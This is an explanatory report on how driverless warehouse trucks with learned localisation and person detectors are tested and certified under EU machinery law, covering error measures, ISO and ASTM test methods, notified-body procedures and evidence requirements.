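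A manufacturer might separate the tasks on paper, so that the learned localisation serves "navigation" and a small conventional program enforces the speed limit. But the program cannot enforce the limit in the right place if it receives the wrong position, so the second test still applies to the localisation. The first test may apply as well, because the exclusion in the European Union's recital covers only systems intended "solely" for such purposes, and software that is also used to slow the truck down for people has another purpose.

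The dock shows how much the answer depends on the site. With a sturdy kerb in place, the software only has to prevent bumps, but without it the same software, with the same errors, would be the only protection against a fall. A manufacturer who relies on that kerb has to make it a condition of use, and somebody has to check that it is there.

### What to measure

"Accurate to two centimetres" can describe several properties, and a truck may be good at one and poor at another.

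| Measure | Meaning | Example for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | Distance between estimated and true position in the building | Decides whether it stops before the dock edge |
| Relative error | Error in position relative to a nearby object, or in the movement since an earlier point | Decides whether the forks enter the pallet |
| Repeatability | Scatter of positions when the truck returns to the same point | It may stop within 1 cm of the same spot every time, 40 cm from the right one |
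| Heading error | Difference between estimated and true direction | One degree shifts it 35 cm sideways over 20 m |
| Unnoticed loss of position | Share of badly wrong estimates that raise no alarm, and the delay before an alarm | An alarm after 2 seconds means 3 m of driving before it starts to stop |
| Recovery time | Time until it has found its true position again | Harmless if it stands still; dangerous if it drives while searching |
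| Obstacle clearance | Smallest gap between the truck or its load and its surroundings | Shows whether a person could be trapped |

After racks are moved, a truck can have an absolute position error but no error relative to the racks. Suppose the operator has moved one row of racks 30 centimetres towards the dock edge, and the localisation software shifts each laser scan until its average mismatch with the map is zero. If half the points in a scan come from the moved row, the position estimate is off by 15 centimetres, and the software may be able to detect the error from the poor fit. If all the points come from that row, the estimate is off by the full 30 centimetres and the fit is perfect. The truck is then correctly positioned relative to the racks but 30 centimetres closer to the dock edge than the software calculates.

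### A small average and a rare large error

Suppose an aisle ends at the dock, and the truck has to stop 50 centimetres before the edge. Program A estimates the position along the aisle with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. Program B has a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, but because the racks look alike, it matches the scan to the neighbouring bay in one approach out of 1,000. Its position estimate is then off by the width of a bay, 2.7 metres.

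| Size of error | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.0 cm | 1.9 cm |
| Not exceeded in 95 per cent of approaches | 9.8 cm | 3.9 cm |
| Not exceeded in 99 per cent | 12.9 cm | 5.2 cm |
| Not exceeded in 99.99 per cent | 19.5 cm | 2.7 m |

Program B would look better on a data sheet that listed any of the first three rows. But if half of B's wrong matches place the truck one bay too far back, the truck will drive off the dock in one approach out of 2,000. At two approaches an hour, that is one fall every 1,000 hours, a rate 1,000 times the limit for PL d. Program A would need an error of ten standard deviations to drive the truck off the dock, which would practically never happen if its errors follow a normal distribution that far out.

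The manufacturer therefore needs an error bound, a distance that the error has at most a stated probability of exceeding. In aircraft that navigate by satellite, the receiver continuously calculates such a bound and raises an alarm when it becomes too large for the manoeuvre. For the truck at PL d, the probability of an error of more than 50 centimetres towards the edge must stay below 5 × 10⁻⁷ per approach.

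Tests have to support that probability with a stated confidence. For 95 per cent confidence, the rule of three requires about 6 million approaches without a larger error, which would take one truck almost six years at 30 seconds each. PL b allows ten times as many dangerous failures, so testing for it would require 600,000 approaches, or about seven months.

An independent check is quicker. Pepperl+Fuchs combines laser localisation with a radio tag in the floor, which a reader under the truck detects when it passes directly above. Suppose the truck may enter the last stretch before the dock only if it has just read the correct tag in the expected place. If this check catches 99.9 per cent of B's wrong matches, the probability of a fall drops to 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is at the limit for PL d. Catching 99 per cent would be enough for PL b.

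A site can also avoid the matching problem by using printed code tape. Pepperl+Fuchs (2023) describes a reader that finds its absolute position from the tape, is rated PL e and is accurate to 0.2 millimetres. It works only where the operator has laid tape, but a few metres in front of a dock may be enough.

### What the standard test courses cover

ISO's *Robotics* (2024), the second edition of ISO 18646-2, contains the most systematic set of navigation tests. ISO wrote it for service robots, and the scope rules out its use for verifying safety requirements. Its methods are still useful for a truck. They cover six subjects:

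- pose accuracy and repeatability, where a pose is a position with a heading
- detecting obstacles
- avoiding obstacles
- deviation from a planned path
- passing through a narrow gap
- the accuracy of the robot's map

The last three are new in this edition. For the pose tests, the robot drives to a commanded pose several times, and the tester measures the pose it reaches each time. The distance between the mean position and the commanded position gives the accuracy, and the scatter around the mean gives the repeatability. Unless the manufacturer specifies another distance, the path length is the robot's width rounded up to the next half metre and multiplied by five. A truck one metre wide drives a straight path of 5 metres. If its wheel measurements drift by 1 per cent, it is 5 centimetres off at the end of the test, but it could be 50 centimetres off at the end of a 50-metre aisle with no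 landmarks.

Program B would do very well in such a test. Thirty trials have only a 3 per cent chance of including a wrong match, and one wrong match would shift the mean by 9 centimetres. A tester should therefore always report the largest error as well as the mean.

The test conditions are also easy for the robot, with a hard, even, horizontal floor and light between 100 and 1,000 lux. The standard mentions in a note that reflectivity can affect performance, but doesn't include it in the conditions. Reflectivity matters in a warehouse full of shrink-wrap and polished steel. If a laser beam bounces off a shiny panel 2 metres away and hits a rack 3 metres further on, the scanner measures 5 metres and registers an opening where the panel is.

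ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Navigation* was written for driverless vehicles in factories and warehouses, and ASTM still lists the 2021 edition as active. The tester builds a straight aisle or an intersection from panels, laser beams or floor markings. The aisles must be at least four times as long as the vehicle and at least 4 metres long. The vehicle drives from a start line to a goal line by any route, and it fails if it touches a wall or crosses a boundary. It also fails if its safety scanner stops it because a wall has entered the stop zone, so in this test a safe stop does not excuse a navigation error. The tester can also narrow the aisle step by step to find the smallest width the vehicle can drive through.

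Under this method, a tester needs 299 runs without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the vehicle succeeds in at least 99 per cent of runs. For 99 per cent confidence the tester needs 459, and for the weakest claim in the standard only 16. At half a minute each, 299 runs take two and a half hours, which is practical for any manufacturer, but they support an error bound of only one in 100, and the dock needs one in two million. Program B would have a 74 per cent chance of passing the 299-run test, even on a course that reproduced the repeating racks and an intersection where a wrong match would send the truck into a wall.

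ASTM's *Standard Practice for Recording the A-UGV Test Configuration* notes that a vehicle that updates its map as it drives may behave differently in repeated runs from one with a fixed map. By the hundredth run, its map of the test course may be far more accurate than any it could make of a warehouse where the pallets change daily. The tester should either restore the original map before each run or test the vehicle in changing surroundings.

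ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Confirming the Docking Performance of A-UGVs* (2021) covers where the vehicle stops after the goal line, which the navigation test does not assess. It measures how repeatably a vehicle positions itself at a fixed location or relative to a dock, a station where it loads or charges. A good result matters for picking up pallets, but it does not show that the vehicle will stay away from an edge, because the vehicle can use the station itself to correct its position. A revision begun in October 2024 is intended to extend the test from single robots to fleets.

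The navigation course allows any number of stationary obstacles, but the committee has left moving ones, such as crowds, to a future standard. At a shift change, people may block most of the laser beams from reaching the racks, and the software has to estimate the truck's position from the remaining beams. A manufacturer can test this by having 20 or 30 assistants walk around the truck while an external camera system records its true position.

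### Getting the truck lost on purpose

Instead of waiting for a wrong match that occurs once in 1,000 approaches, the tester can cause one. ASTM's *New Practice for Implementing Forcibly Unlocalized Conditions on A-UGV Test Methods* (2023), still a draft, describes tests in which somebody creates a mismatch between a vehicle's actual and recorded positions, for example by switching it off, moving it and switching it on again. It warns that a vehicle in this state may "react unpredictably". Slipping wheels can cause the same mismatch during a journey.

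Forced displacement is a form of fault injection for localisation. The most revealing displacement for the truck is exactly one rack bay, because the new view looks almost the same as the old one. The tester records whether the truck detects the displacement, how far it drives before it does, and whether it then finds its true position or reports high confidence in another wrong one. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the truck detects at least 99.9 per cent of such displacements, the tester needs 2,995 trials with no missed detections, which take about 100 hours at two minutes each. The result applies to wrong matches in service only if the forced displacements resemble them, so the tester should also force some while the truck is moving.

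These tests also fill a gap in the draft truck standard's method for PL b. DIN lists diagnostic coverage and the mean time to a dangerous failure among the method's elements. The mean time to failure does not cover wrong matches, so the manufacturer has to account for them in the diagnostic coverage or in the distances the truck keeps. The draft also has headings for calculating those distances and for map errors. For example, if the clearance must never fall below 50 centimetres, and the position can be off by up to 10 centimetres and the map by up to 5, the route has to be planned with a clearance of 65 centimetres.

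### Steering without a position estimate

An end-to-end navigation network turns camera images directly into steering and speed, without first calculating a position. Most of the measures above therefore do not apply to it. The network cannot signal a localization failure, and testers have no estimated position to compare with the true one. They can still measure where the truck goes.

ASTM's aisle course suits such a network because it prescribes no route and applies the same test to every method of navigation. The tester should record the smallest clearance in each run as well as whether the truck passed. A network that clears every wall by 2 centimetres gets the same perfect score as one that clears them by 30, but is much closer to failing. The tester should also do separate runs with moved racks, unfamiliar goods and reflections, since any of these could change the network's steering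 without any fault in the truck. After the network is retrained, the tester should restart the count of runs from zero.

ISO's draft truck standard excludes hazards related to "self-evolving behaviour or logic" from its scope and gives artificial intelligence as the example. It is debatable whether a network with fixed weights evolves, but a manufacturer can hardly rely on the standard to show that a truck guided by one will stay away from a dock.

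If the network alone keeps the truck from the edge, it is a safety component under both legal tests, and to reach PL d it would have to fail no more than once in two million approaches to the edge. If the site has a kerb, or a code tape with a conventional controller that cuts the drive, the network no longer has to meet that requirement. It can then choose the truck's route through the aisles, as long as it cannot override the controller or change the truck's speed limits and protective fields.

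## What evidence must an assessor see, and who must assess?

Before a truck can go on sale, someone must confirm that it stops for people and stays away from the dock edge. For most machines in the EU, the manufacturer tests the machine, compiles the technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking. The Machinery Regulation requires assessment by an independent notified body only for a short list of categories. Certifiers, manufacturers and the drafters of the official guide disagree about whether a truck with a learned person detector is on that list.

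### The categories in Annex I

The list, in Annex I of the regulation, has two parts. According to the European Parliament, Part A makes third-party assessment compulsory for six categories. Four are conventional, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. Category 5 covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. Category 6 covers machinery with built-in systems of this kind that have not been sold separately, and applies only to those systems.

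For products in Part B, the manufacturer can still do the assessment itself if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise it needs a notified body, as the European Commission explained to its machinery expert group in April 2026. Part B includes protective devices that detect people, such as safety laser scanners, when they are sold separately. Driverless industrial trucks themselves are in neither Part A nor Part B, so whether a truck needs a notified body depends on the device it uses to detect people.

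### Does a frozen model evolve?

Most developers train a detector, fix its weights and deliver it in that state. Two readings of the undefined term "self-evolving" have emerged.

On the narrow reading, a detector with fixed weights does not evolve, because its response to a given picture never changes. Recital 55 of the regulation supports this reading. Under the recital, third-party assessment should not extend to software that can neither learn nor evolve and is programmed only for certain automated functions (quoted in Gorenflos López, 2025, *Regulierte Intelligenz*, a presentation by a policy officer of the German machinery association VDMA).

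Intertek (2025), a certification company, defends the broad reading, under which models frozen after training still count. It argues that these models are unpredictable because their behaviour was learned, whenever the learning took place. Intertek also says that the vast majority of AI systems in use no longer learn after delivery. If so, the narrow reading would leave categories 5 and 6 almost empty. Intertek sells assurance services for AI systems, so it would benefit if the broad reading were adopted.

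The recital supports the narrow reading less than it first appears to, because it sets two conditions and a frozen detector may meet only one. The detector cannot learn, but nobody programmed it to recognise a crouching man. Gorenflos López places such software on a scale with many gradations and suggests that the official guide might settle the matter.

The broad reading fits the purpose of Part A better. Under the European Union's criteria, a category with a serious inherent risk belongs in Part A if, for example, harmonised standards are lacking or methods of risk assessment for a new technology are uncertain. Both are true of frozen networks. But the narrow reading fits the wording better, because the broad reading would cover every model that uses machine learning and so make the word "self-evolving" nearly redundant. A court could reasonably adopt either reading.

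Regular updates make the distinction even less clear. Suppose the trucks send their recordings to the manufacturer, which retrains the detector and installs new weights every three months. No single truck changes itself, and an engineer approves each version. If retraining, approval and installation were all automatic, it would be hard to deny that the fleet's behaviour evolves.

### What the official guidance settles

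The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, include an example similar to the truck's detector. Under the draft, a vision system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop or slows the robot is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent injury. The example does not settle whether the system counts as self-evolving once its weights are fixed. The draft also predates the July amendment that moved machinery within the AI Act.

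The guide to the Machinery Regulation should address that question directly, but its drafters have struggled to agree. In November 2025, the subgroup on AI-powered safety functions had 41 members and planned three drafting teams (Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, 2025). The *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, 2026) noted a "wide variety of positions", which had led the subgroup's leader to write a base text for everyone to comment on.

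Four chapters of the guide appeared in October 2026 and the expert group endorsed them on 5 November, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. They cover corruption and control systems, seating, vibration and overhead power lines. The text on AI-based safety functions was left out because the Editorial Group had not fully approved it. Even a finished guide would not end the dispute, because only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025).

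### What each reading means for the truck

| Design | If a frozen model does not count | If a frozen model counts |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only assists; scanner performs the safety function | Manufacturer assesses | Manufacturer assesses |
| Frozen detector, built into the truck, can trigger or cancel a stop | Manufacturer assesses | Notified body assesses the detector |
| Same detector in a safety camera sold separately | Notified body, unless harmonised standards cover everything | Notified body |
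| Detector keeps learning on the truck | Notified body | Notified body |

The choice of reading matters most for a frozen detector built into the truck. A safety component counts as high-risk, and so falls under the AI requirements due by August 2028, only if third-party assessment is compulsory. On the narrow reading, the manufacturer would avoid both the independent assessor and the new accuracy and robustness requirements by fixing the weights before delivery. The general requirements of Annex III would still apply.

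It is also odd that a camera supplier could need a notified body while a truck manufacturer that builds the same detector into its own product would not. For classification, the Commission's draft guidelines treat both parts of Annex I as third-party assessment, even where the manufacturer may use harmonised standards instead. Under that approach, the separately sold camera would be high-risk on either reading.

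Until the guide or a court settles the question, it is safer for a manufacturer to plan for independent assessment of the detector or to leave stopping to the scanner. If it assesses the detector itself and a court later adopts the broad reading, it will have sold every truck without a compulsory certificate. A manufacturer that chose independent assessment will have lost a fee and some months if the narrow reading prevails.

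### Three assessment procedures

For products in Part A, the manufacturer can choose between three procedures, which EU law calls modules.

| Procedure | What the notified body examines | Suitability for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| EU type-examination (module B), followed by internal production control (module C) | The design and a representative specimen; the manufacturer then checks that production matches it | Good for a model with a stable detector |
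| Full quality assurance (module H) | The manufacturer's quality system for design, production and testing | Better for frequent updates, but only if the system includes adequate tests |
| Unit verification (module G) | Each individual machine | Practical for a one-off machine, wasteful for 1,000 identical trucks |

A quality system under module H has to set a limit on misses and block any release that exceeds it, because a well-run process does not guarantee a good detector.

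According to the common positions in the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), a body that assesses machinery in category 6 examines only the embedded system and not the complete machine. This follows the wording of the law, but it means that the body assesses the detector without the brakes. The target of one miss in ten million assumes that the truck stops in 1.6 metres. If worn brakes lengthen that to 2 metres, the detector has six images instead of nine in which to find a person three metres ahead. The certificate should therefore state the assumed stopping distance, speed and encounter rate, and the manufacturer has to show that the finished truck matches them.

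A type-examination certificate lasts at most five years from the date of issue, but manufacturers can use certificates under the new regulation only from 20 January 2027. So a certificate issued on 20 July 2026 would be usable for at most four and a half years.

Certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire but do not cover the new requirements. The April 2026 minutes allow a notified body to issue a supplementary certificate that covers only AI safety, cybersecurity or both. A manufacturer with a certificate for a conventional safety device would not need to repeat the whole examination after adding a learned component.

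### Which bodies can assess a learned detector?

TÜV Rheinland had become a notified body under the regulation by April 2025, according to Machinery Market's *TÜV Rheinland officially recognised by EU as ‘Notified Body’* (2025). PresseBox reports that TÜV SÜD can offer all three procedures for products in Annex I, and mentions self-evolving safety components as one of the annex's product types. This suggests that TÜV SÜD covers categories 5 and 6, but a manufacturer should confirm this. Member states notify each body for particular products and procedures, and the Commission's public database, NANDO, lists them.

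Being notified for a category does not show how much a body knows about neural networks. The regulation requires each body to have access to the necessary equipment and staff with enough experience for every kind of product it assesses. Neither the body nor its staff may have designed the product or advised on it, and assessors' pay may not depend on the number or results of their assessments. The notified bodies' own sheets also required bodies for categories 5 and 6 to meet four paragraphs of the AI Act on independence and competence, but did not require full designation under that Act.

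The July 2026 amendment removed the basis for this extra condition, because the article the bodies took it from no longer applies to machinery. The amendment also added a list of codes for the AI systems a body may assess under the AI Act, but the list has no code for machinery. For a truck's detector, the competence check apparently depends only on the Machinery Regulation's general requirements, at least until the delegated acts arrive.

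The bodies set up a working group on AI-powered safety features in 2025. They considered creating a permanent group for the subject or assigning it to the existing group on safety components. Their February 2026 address list shows no separate AI group.

### Presumption of conformity

Manufacturers usually follow harmonised standards to avoid arguing about each legal requirement. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the Official Journal, a product that complies with the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. An authority can still challenge the product, but must show what is wrong. The presumption applies only to what the standard covers. If a standard required the truck's manufacturer to declare a miss probability but set no limit, complying with it would not support a claim that one miss in 10,000 is safe.

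The Commission's standardisation request for machinery, adopted in January 2025, covers AI-powered safety features. Three months later, the representative of the European standards bodies knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, and added that few machines seemed to use AI-based safety systems. By April 2026, the standards bodies and the Commission's consultants had nearly finished checking about 670 existing machinery standards against the new regulation. The Commission intends to add restrictions where a standard does not cover new requirements such as AI safety. A standard for trucks might therefore give a presumption of conformity for the brakes but not for the learned detector.

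The duty to involve a notified body applies even when standards are missing. When a manufacturers' association asked whether Part B products could go without third-party assessment if the standards came late, the European Commission said this would not be legally possible.

The European Union's July 2026 amendment added Article 20(10) to the Machinery Regulation. High-risk AI systems that comply with harmonised standards under the AI Act are now presumed to meet the Regulation's Annex III requirements for high-risk AI. The same applies to systems that comply with common specifications, which the Commission can adopt itself when standards are missing. This rule lasts until equivalent standards or specifications exist for machinery.

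This will be of limited use in 2027 because the Commission has not yet written most of the requirements that the presumption would cover. It also does not replace the notified body for products in Part A. On the narrow reading, it does not help with a frozen detector, because such a detector would not be high-risk.

### The standards that do not exist yet

Standards for accuracy and robustness, the two subjects that matter most to whether a robot fails to detect a person, are furthest behind. The standards bodies planned to cover both in one part of prEN 18229, a standard on trustworthy AI. The project pages for DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* show that they have since split the subjects into separate projects, both begun on 4 August 2026. Part 4 covers accuracy, and DIN lists robustness as Part 5.

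Gorenflos López gave a schedule of 52 weeks from the first working draft of an AI standard to publication, but expected most of these standards to run at least a year late. If the first working drafts had gone out on the day the projects began, that schedule would lead to publication in August 2027. A year's delay would move publication to August 2028, just as the requirements take effect, and the Commission would still have to publish the references.

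Other parts of the programme are more advanced. The drafts on cybersecurity (prEN 18282) and risk management (prEN 18228) went out for public enquiry in May 2026. EN 18286, on quality management, reached that stage in October 2025. But EN 18286 describes how a provider should organise its work, so complying with it would not create a presumption that a detector is accurate.

The standards bodies are preparing a standard on corruption of software and data, EN 50742, which they aimed to publish in October 2026. It could help the manufacturer show that nobody can replace the detector's weights unnoticed, but it does not cover how well those weights detect people.

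### The evidence for the truck

Without a standard for accuracy, the manufacturer and the assessor have to agree on the evidence themselves. If the detector can cancel a stop, a reasonable file would contain at least the following:

| Claim | Test | Result to report | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses fewer than one person in ten million | Run it alongside the scanner on working trucks, with frozen weights | Encounters, misses, number of sites, upper limit at 95 per cent confidence | New sites may differ from those in the test |
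| It works in the hardest stated conditions | Paired walks in normal and dim light, including people who crouch or are half hidden | Misses in each condition | A few thousand walks cannot confirm one miss in ten million |
| The truck stops in time | Braking from full speed with a full load and worn brakes | Longest delay and stopping distance | Floors elsewhere may be more slippery |
| Faults lead to a safe stop | Fault injection while a dummy steps out | Diagnostic coverage, weighted by failure rate | Injected faults may not resemble real ones |
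| Printed clothing does not hide people | Walks in plain, ordinary printed and optimised jackets | Missed encounters, the attacker's knowledge and the search effort | A better search might find a pattern that works |
| The truck detects when it is lost | Displacement by one rack bay | Share of displacements missed, distance driven before the alarm | Wrong matches in service may look different |
| The truck runs the tested version | Attempt to load altered weights | Checksum of the tested weights, log of the attempt | Does not show that the tested version is good |

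A written safety argument would connect these rows and record the assumptions they share. If the scanner alone performs the stop, the file becomes much shorter. The manufacturer then needs the scanner's certificate, the protective-field calculation, the braking tests, proof that the learned software cannot interfere, and evidence for any safety function that relies on localisation.

### Test data the developers have not used

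A large test means little if the developers have already used it to choose the detector. Suppose they train 20 versions, each of which misses one person in 500, and test each on a separate set of 2,000 encounters. Any single version has a 1.8 per cent chance of missing nobody, but there is a 31 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 will do so. If the developers submit that version and report only its own test, the rule of three appears to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it misses fewer than one person in 667, although it still misses one in 500.

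An assessor can prevent this by keeping a set of recordings that the developers never see, and by testing only the final version on it. The training and test recordings must come from different sites and show different people. If both include the same worker in the same aisle, the detector may do well because it was trained on images of that worker. The assessor should also ask how many earlier versions the developers tested and what happened to them.

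### Measurements and laboratories

A measurement is traceable when an unbroken chain of calibrations connects the instrument to a recognised reference, with a known uncertainty at every step. Suppose the truck is specified to work in light as dim as 50 lux, and the laboratory's light meter may be wrong by 10 per cent. When the meter reads 50 lux, the true level could be 55, which would make the test easier for the detector. To be sure of testing at 50 lux or less, the laboratory has to dim the lamps until the meter reads 45.

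Timing matters in the same way. If the clocks that record the person's appearance and the detector's response may differ by 0.1 seconds, the truck could be 15 centimetres further along than the test record shows. The people who label the recordings also affect the measurement, so the report should state how often two of them disagreed about whether somebody was in the truck's path.

ISO/IEC 17025 is the general standard for the competence of testing laboratories, but laboratories earn accreditation for particular methods. Experience testing laser scanners with black cylinders does not prepare a laboratory to search for an adversarial pattern. Under the Machinery Regulation, a notified body may subcontract such work with its client's agreement, but the subcontractor must meet the same requirements and the notified body remains fully responsible.

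The regulation also requires notified bodies to have procedures that others can reproduce. Two laboratories that follow the same procedure can still record different numbers of misses. If a detector misses 0.5 per cent of people, one laboratory might record 6 misses in 2,000 walks and the other 14 without either making a mistake. They should compare their confidence limits as well as their counts.

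### How much of the model the assessor needs

An assessor who only wants to count missed people can run recordings through the detector and check its output, without seeing how it works inside. An assessor looking for the printed pattern that most disrupts detection should have the model's weights, because an attacker could extract them from a second-hand truck and would otherwise be able to run a stronger test than the assessor. Checking whether test recordings were also used for training requires at least an inventory of the training data.

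Rules on access to ordinary software don't suit neural networks well. The Machinery Regulation defines source code as software in a programming language that is "unambiguous and understandable to humans". A neural network's weights hardly meet that description, so a right to see the source code might give an assessor the program that loads the network but not the network itself. The contract between the manufacturer and the notified body should therefore mention the weights explicitly.

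Manufacturers have a legitimate reason to protect a detector's weights, because a competitor could use them to copy it. The regulation already requires a notified body's staff to keep professional secrecy and protect trade secrets. If a camera supplier will not show the truck manufacturer its weights, it can show them directly to the notified body or let the assessor run the attack search on the supplier's premises.

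### Retesting after an update

A type-examination certificate covers the design that the notified body examined. The manufacturer must inform the body of changes that may affect conformity, which clearly include new weights in a detector that can cancel a stop. If the manufacturer updates the weights every three months, the body would have to review up to 19 updates in five years.

The manufacturer can replay recorded encounters through a new version instead of repeating every test on the road. The images from 30 million encounters, at nine images each and half a megabyte per image, take up 135 terabytes, and 100 computers can replay them in about three days. The replay is valid as long as the camera and its mounting are the same and the developers did not use those recordings to train or select the new version. Developers will want to learn from every miss, so a collection becomes less useful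 as a test the more it is used. A thousand trucks would need 125 days to record a new one, enough for nearly three updates a year.

Different changes need different tests. If the manufacturer raises the confidence threshold, it can recalculate the misses from stored outputs. A new lens makes the old recordings unreliable, so the count of encounters has to start again. If the model's weights change, the assessor should also repeat the search for printed patterns that fool it.

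Another rule covers changes by the truck's owner. Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties. A modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it makes additional protective measures necessary. For a change to the safety controls, those measures must be new guards or protective devices that require altering the existing safety control system.

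This definition suits mechanical changes better than changes to a trained model. Suppose a warehouse operator retrains the detector on its own recordings and the detector starts to miss people carrying panels. The retraining counts as a substantial modification if the remedy is an extra scanner wired into the safety controls, but it may not if the remedy is to reinstall the old weights, even though the danger was the same. The manufacturer can avoid the problem by making the truck reject any weights the manufacturer has not signed.

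### What manufacturers, notified bodies and unions want

In the *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), several manufacturers' associations asked for categories 5 and 6 to be postponed because uncertainty about their meaning affects the choice of safety architecture and software design. They warned that companies might interpret the new provisions differently. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, the signatories included FEM, which represents makers of materials-handling equipment. An updated version in early 2026 dropped the request to postpone categories 5 and 6 without giving a reason and concentrated on cybersecurity.

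In its comments on the draft amendment, VDMA asked for a more lasting change. It wanted manufacturers to keep their choice of assessment procedure, including the option of relying on harmonised standards. A high-risk AI component alone should not force them to use a third party if the product law does not. VDMA also proposed that a component should count as a safety component only if the product can function without it or with a normal component in its place. The truck's person detector would still have qualified, but its localisation software would not, even where an error could send the truck off a dock, because the truck cannot drive without that software. The final text did not include this proposed definition.

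According to IBF Solutions, ETUC opposes postponement because machines that use AI for safety functions are high-risk for good reason, which makes independent assessment crucial. In CEN-CENELEC's *‘Don’t Stop Me Now’*, ETUC adds that the obligations are already clear, that notified bodies can obtain accreditation without harmonised standards, and that the wait for the guide could last indefinitely.

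ETUC is right that assessment can begin without standards, and the guide's delays support its last point. Its claim that the obligations are clear is less convincing, because the guide's drafters have spent more than a year on the meaning of categories 5 and 6. So the manufacturers' complaint about uncertainty was reasonable, but a delay would have left workers with a detector that only its maker had assessed.

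The notified bodies have mostly addressed the scope of their own task, such as which part of the machine they examine and which qualifications they need. As of May 2026, their common sheets do not state how many people a detector may miss or how many encounters a test should include. One body might therefore accept 2,000 staged walks while another asks for millions of recorded encounters, and a manufacturer could choose the less demanding one. Before any standard arrives, the bodies could reduce this problem by agreeing that every certificate for a person detector must state the number of encounters, sites and misses in the supporting evidence.
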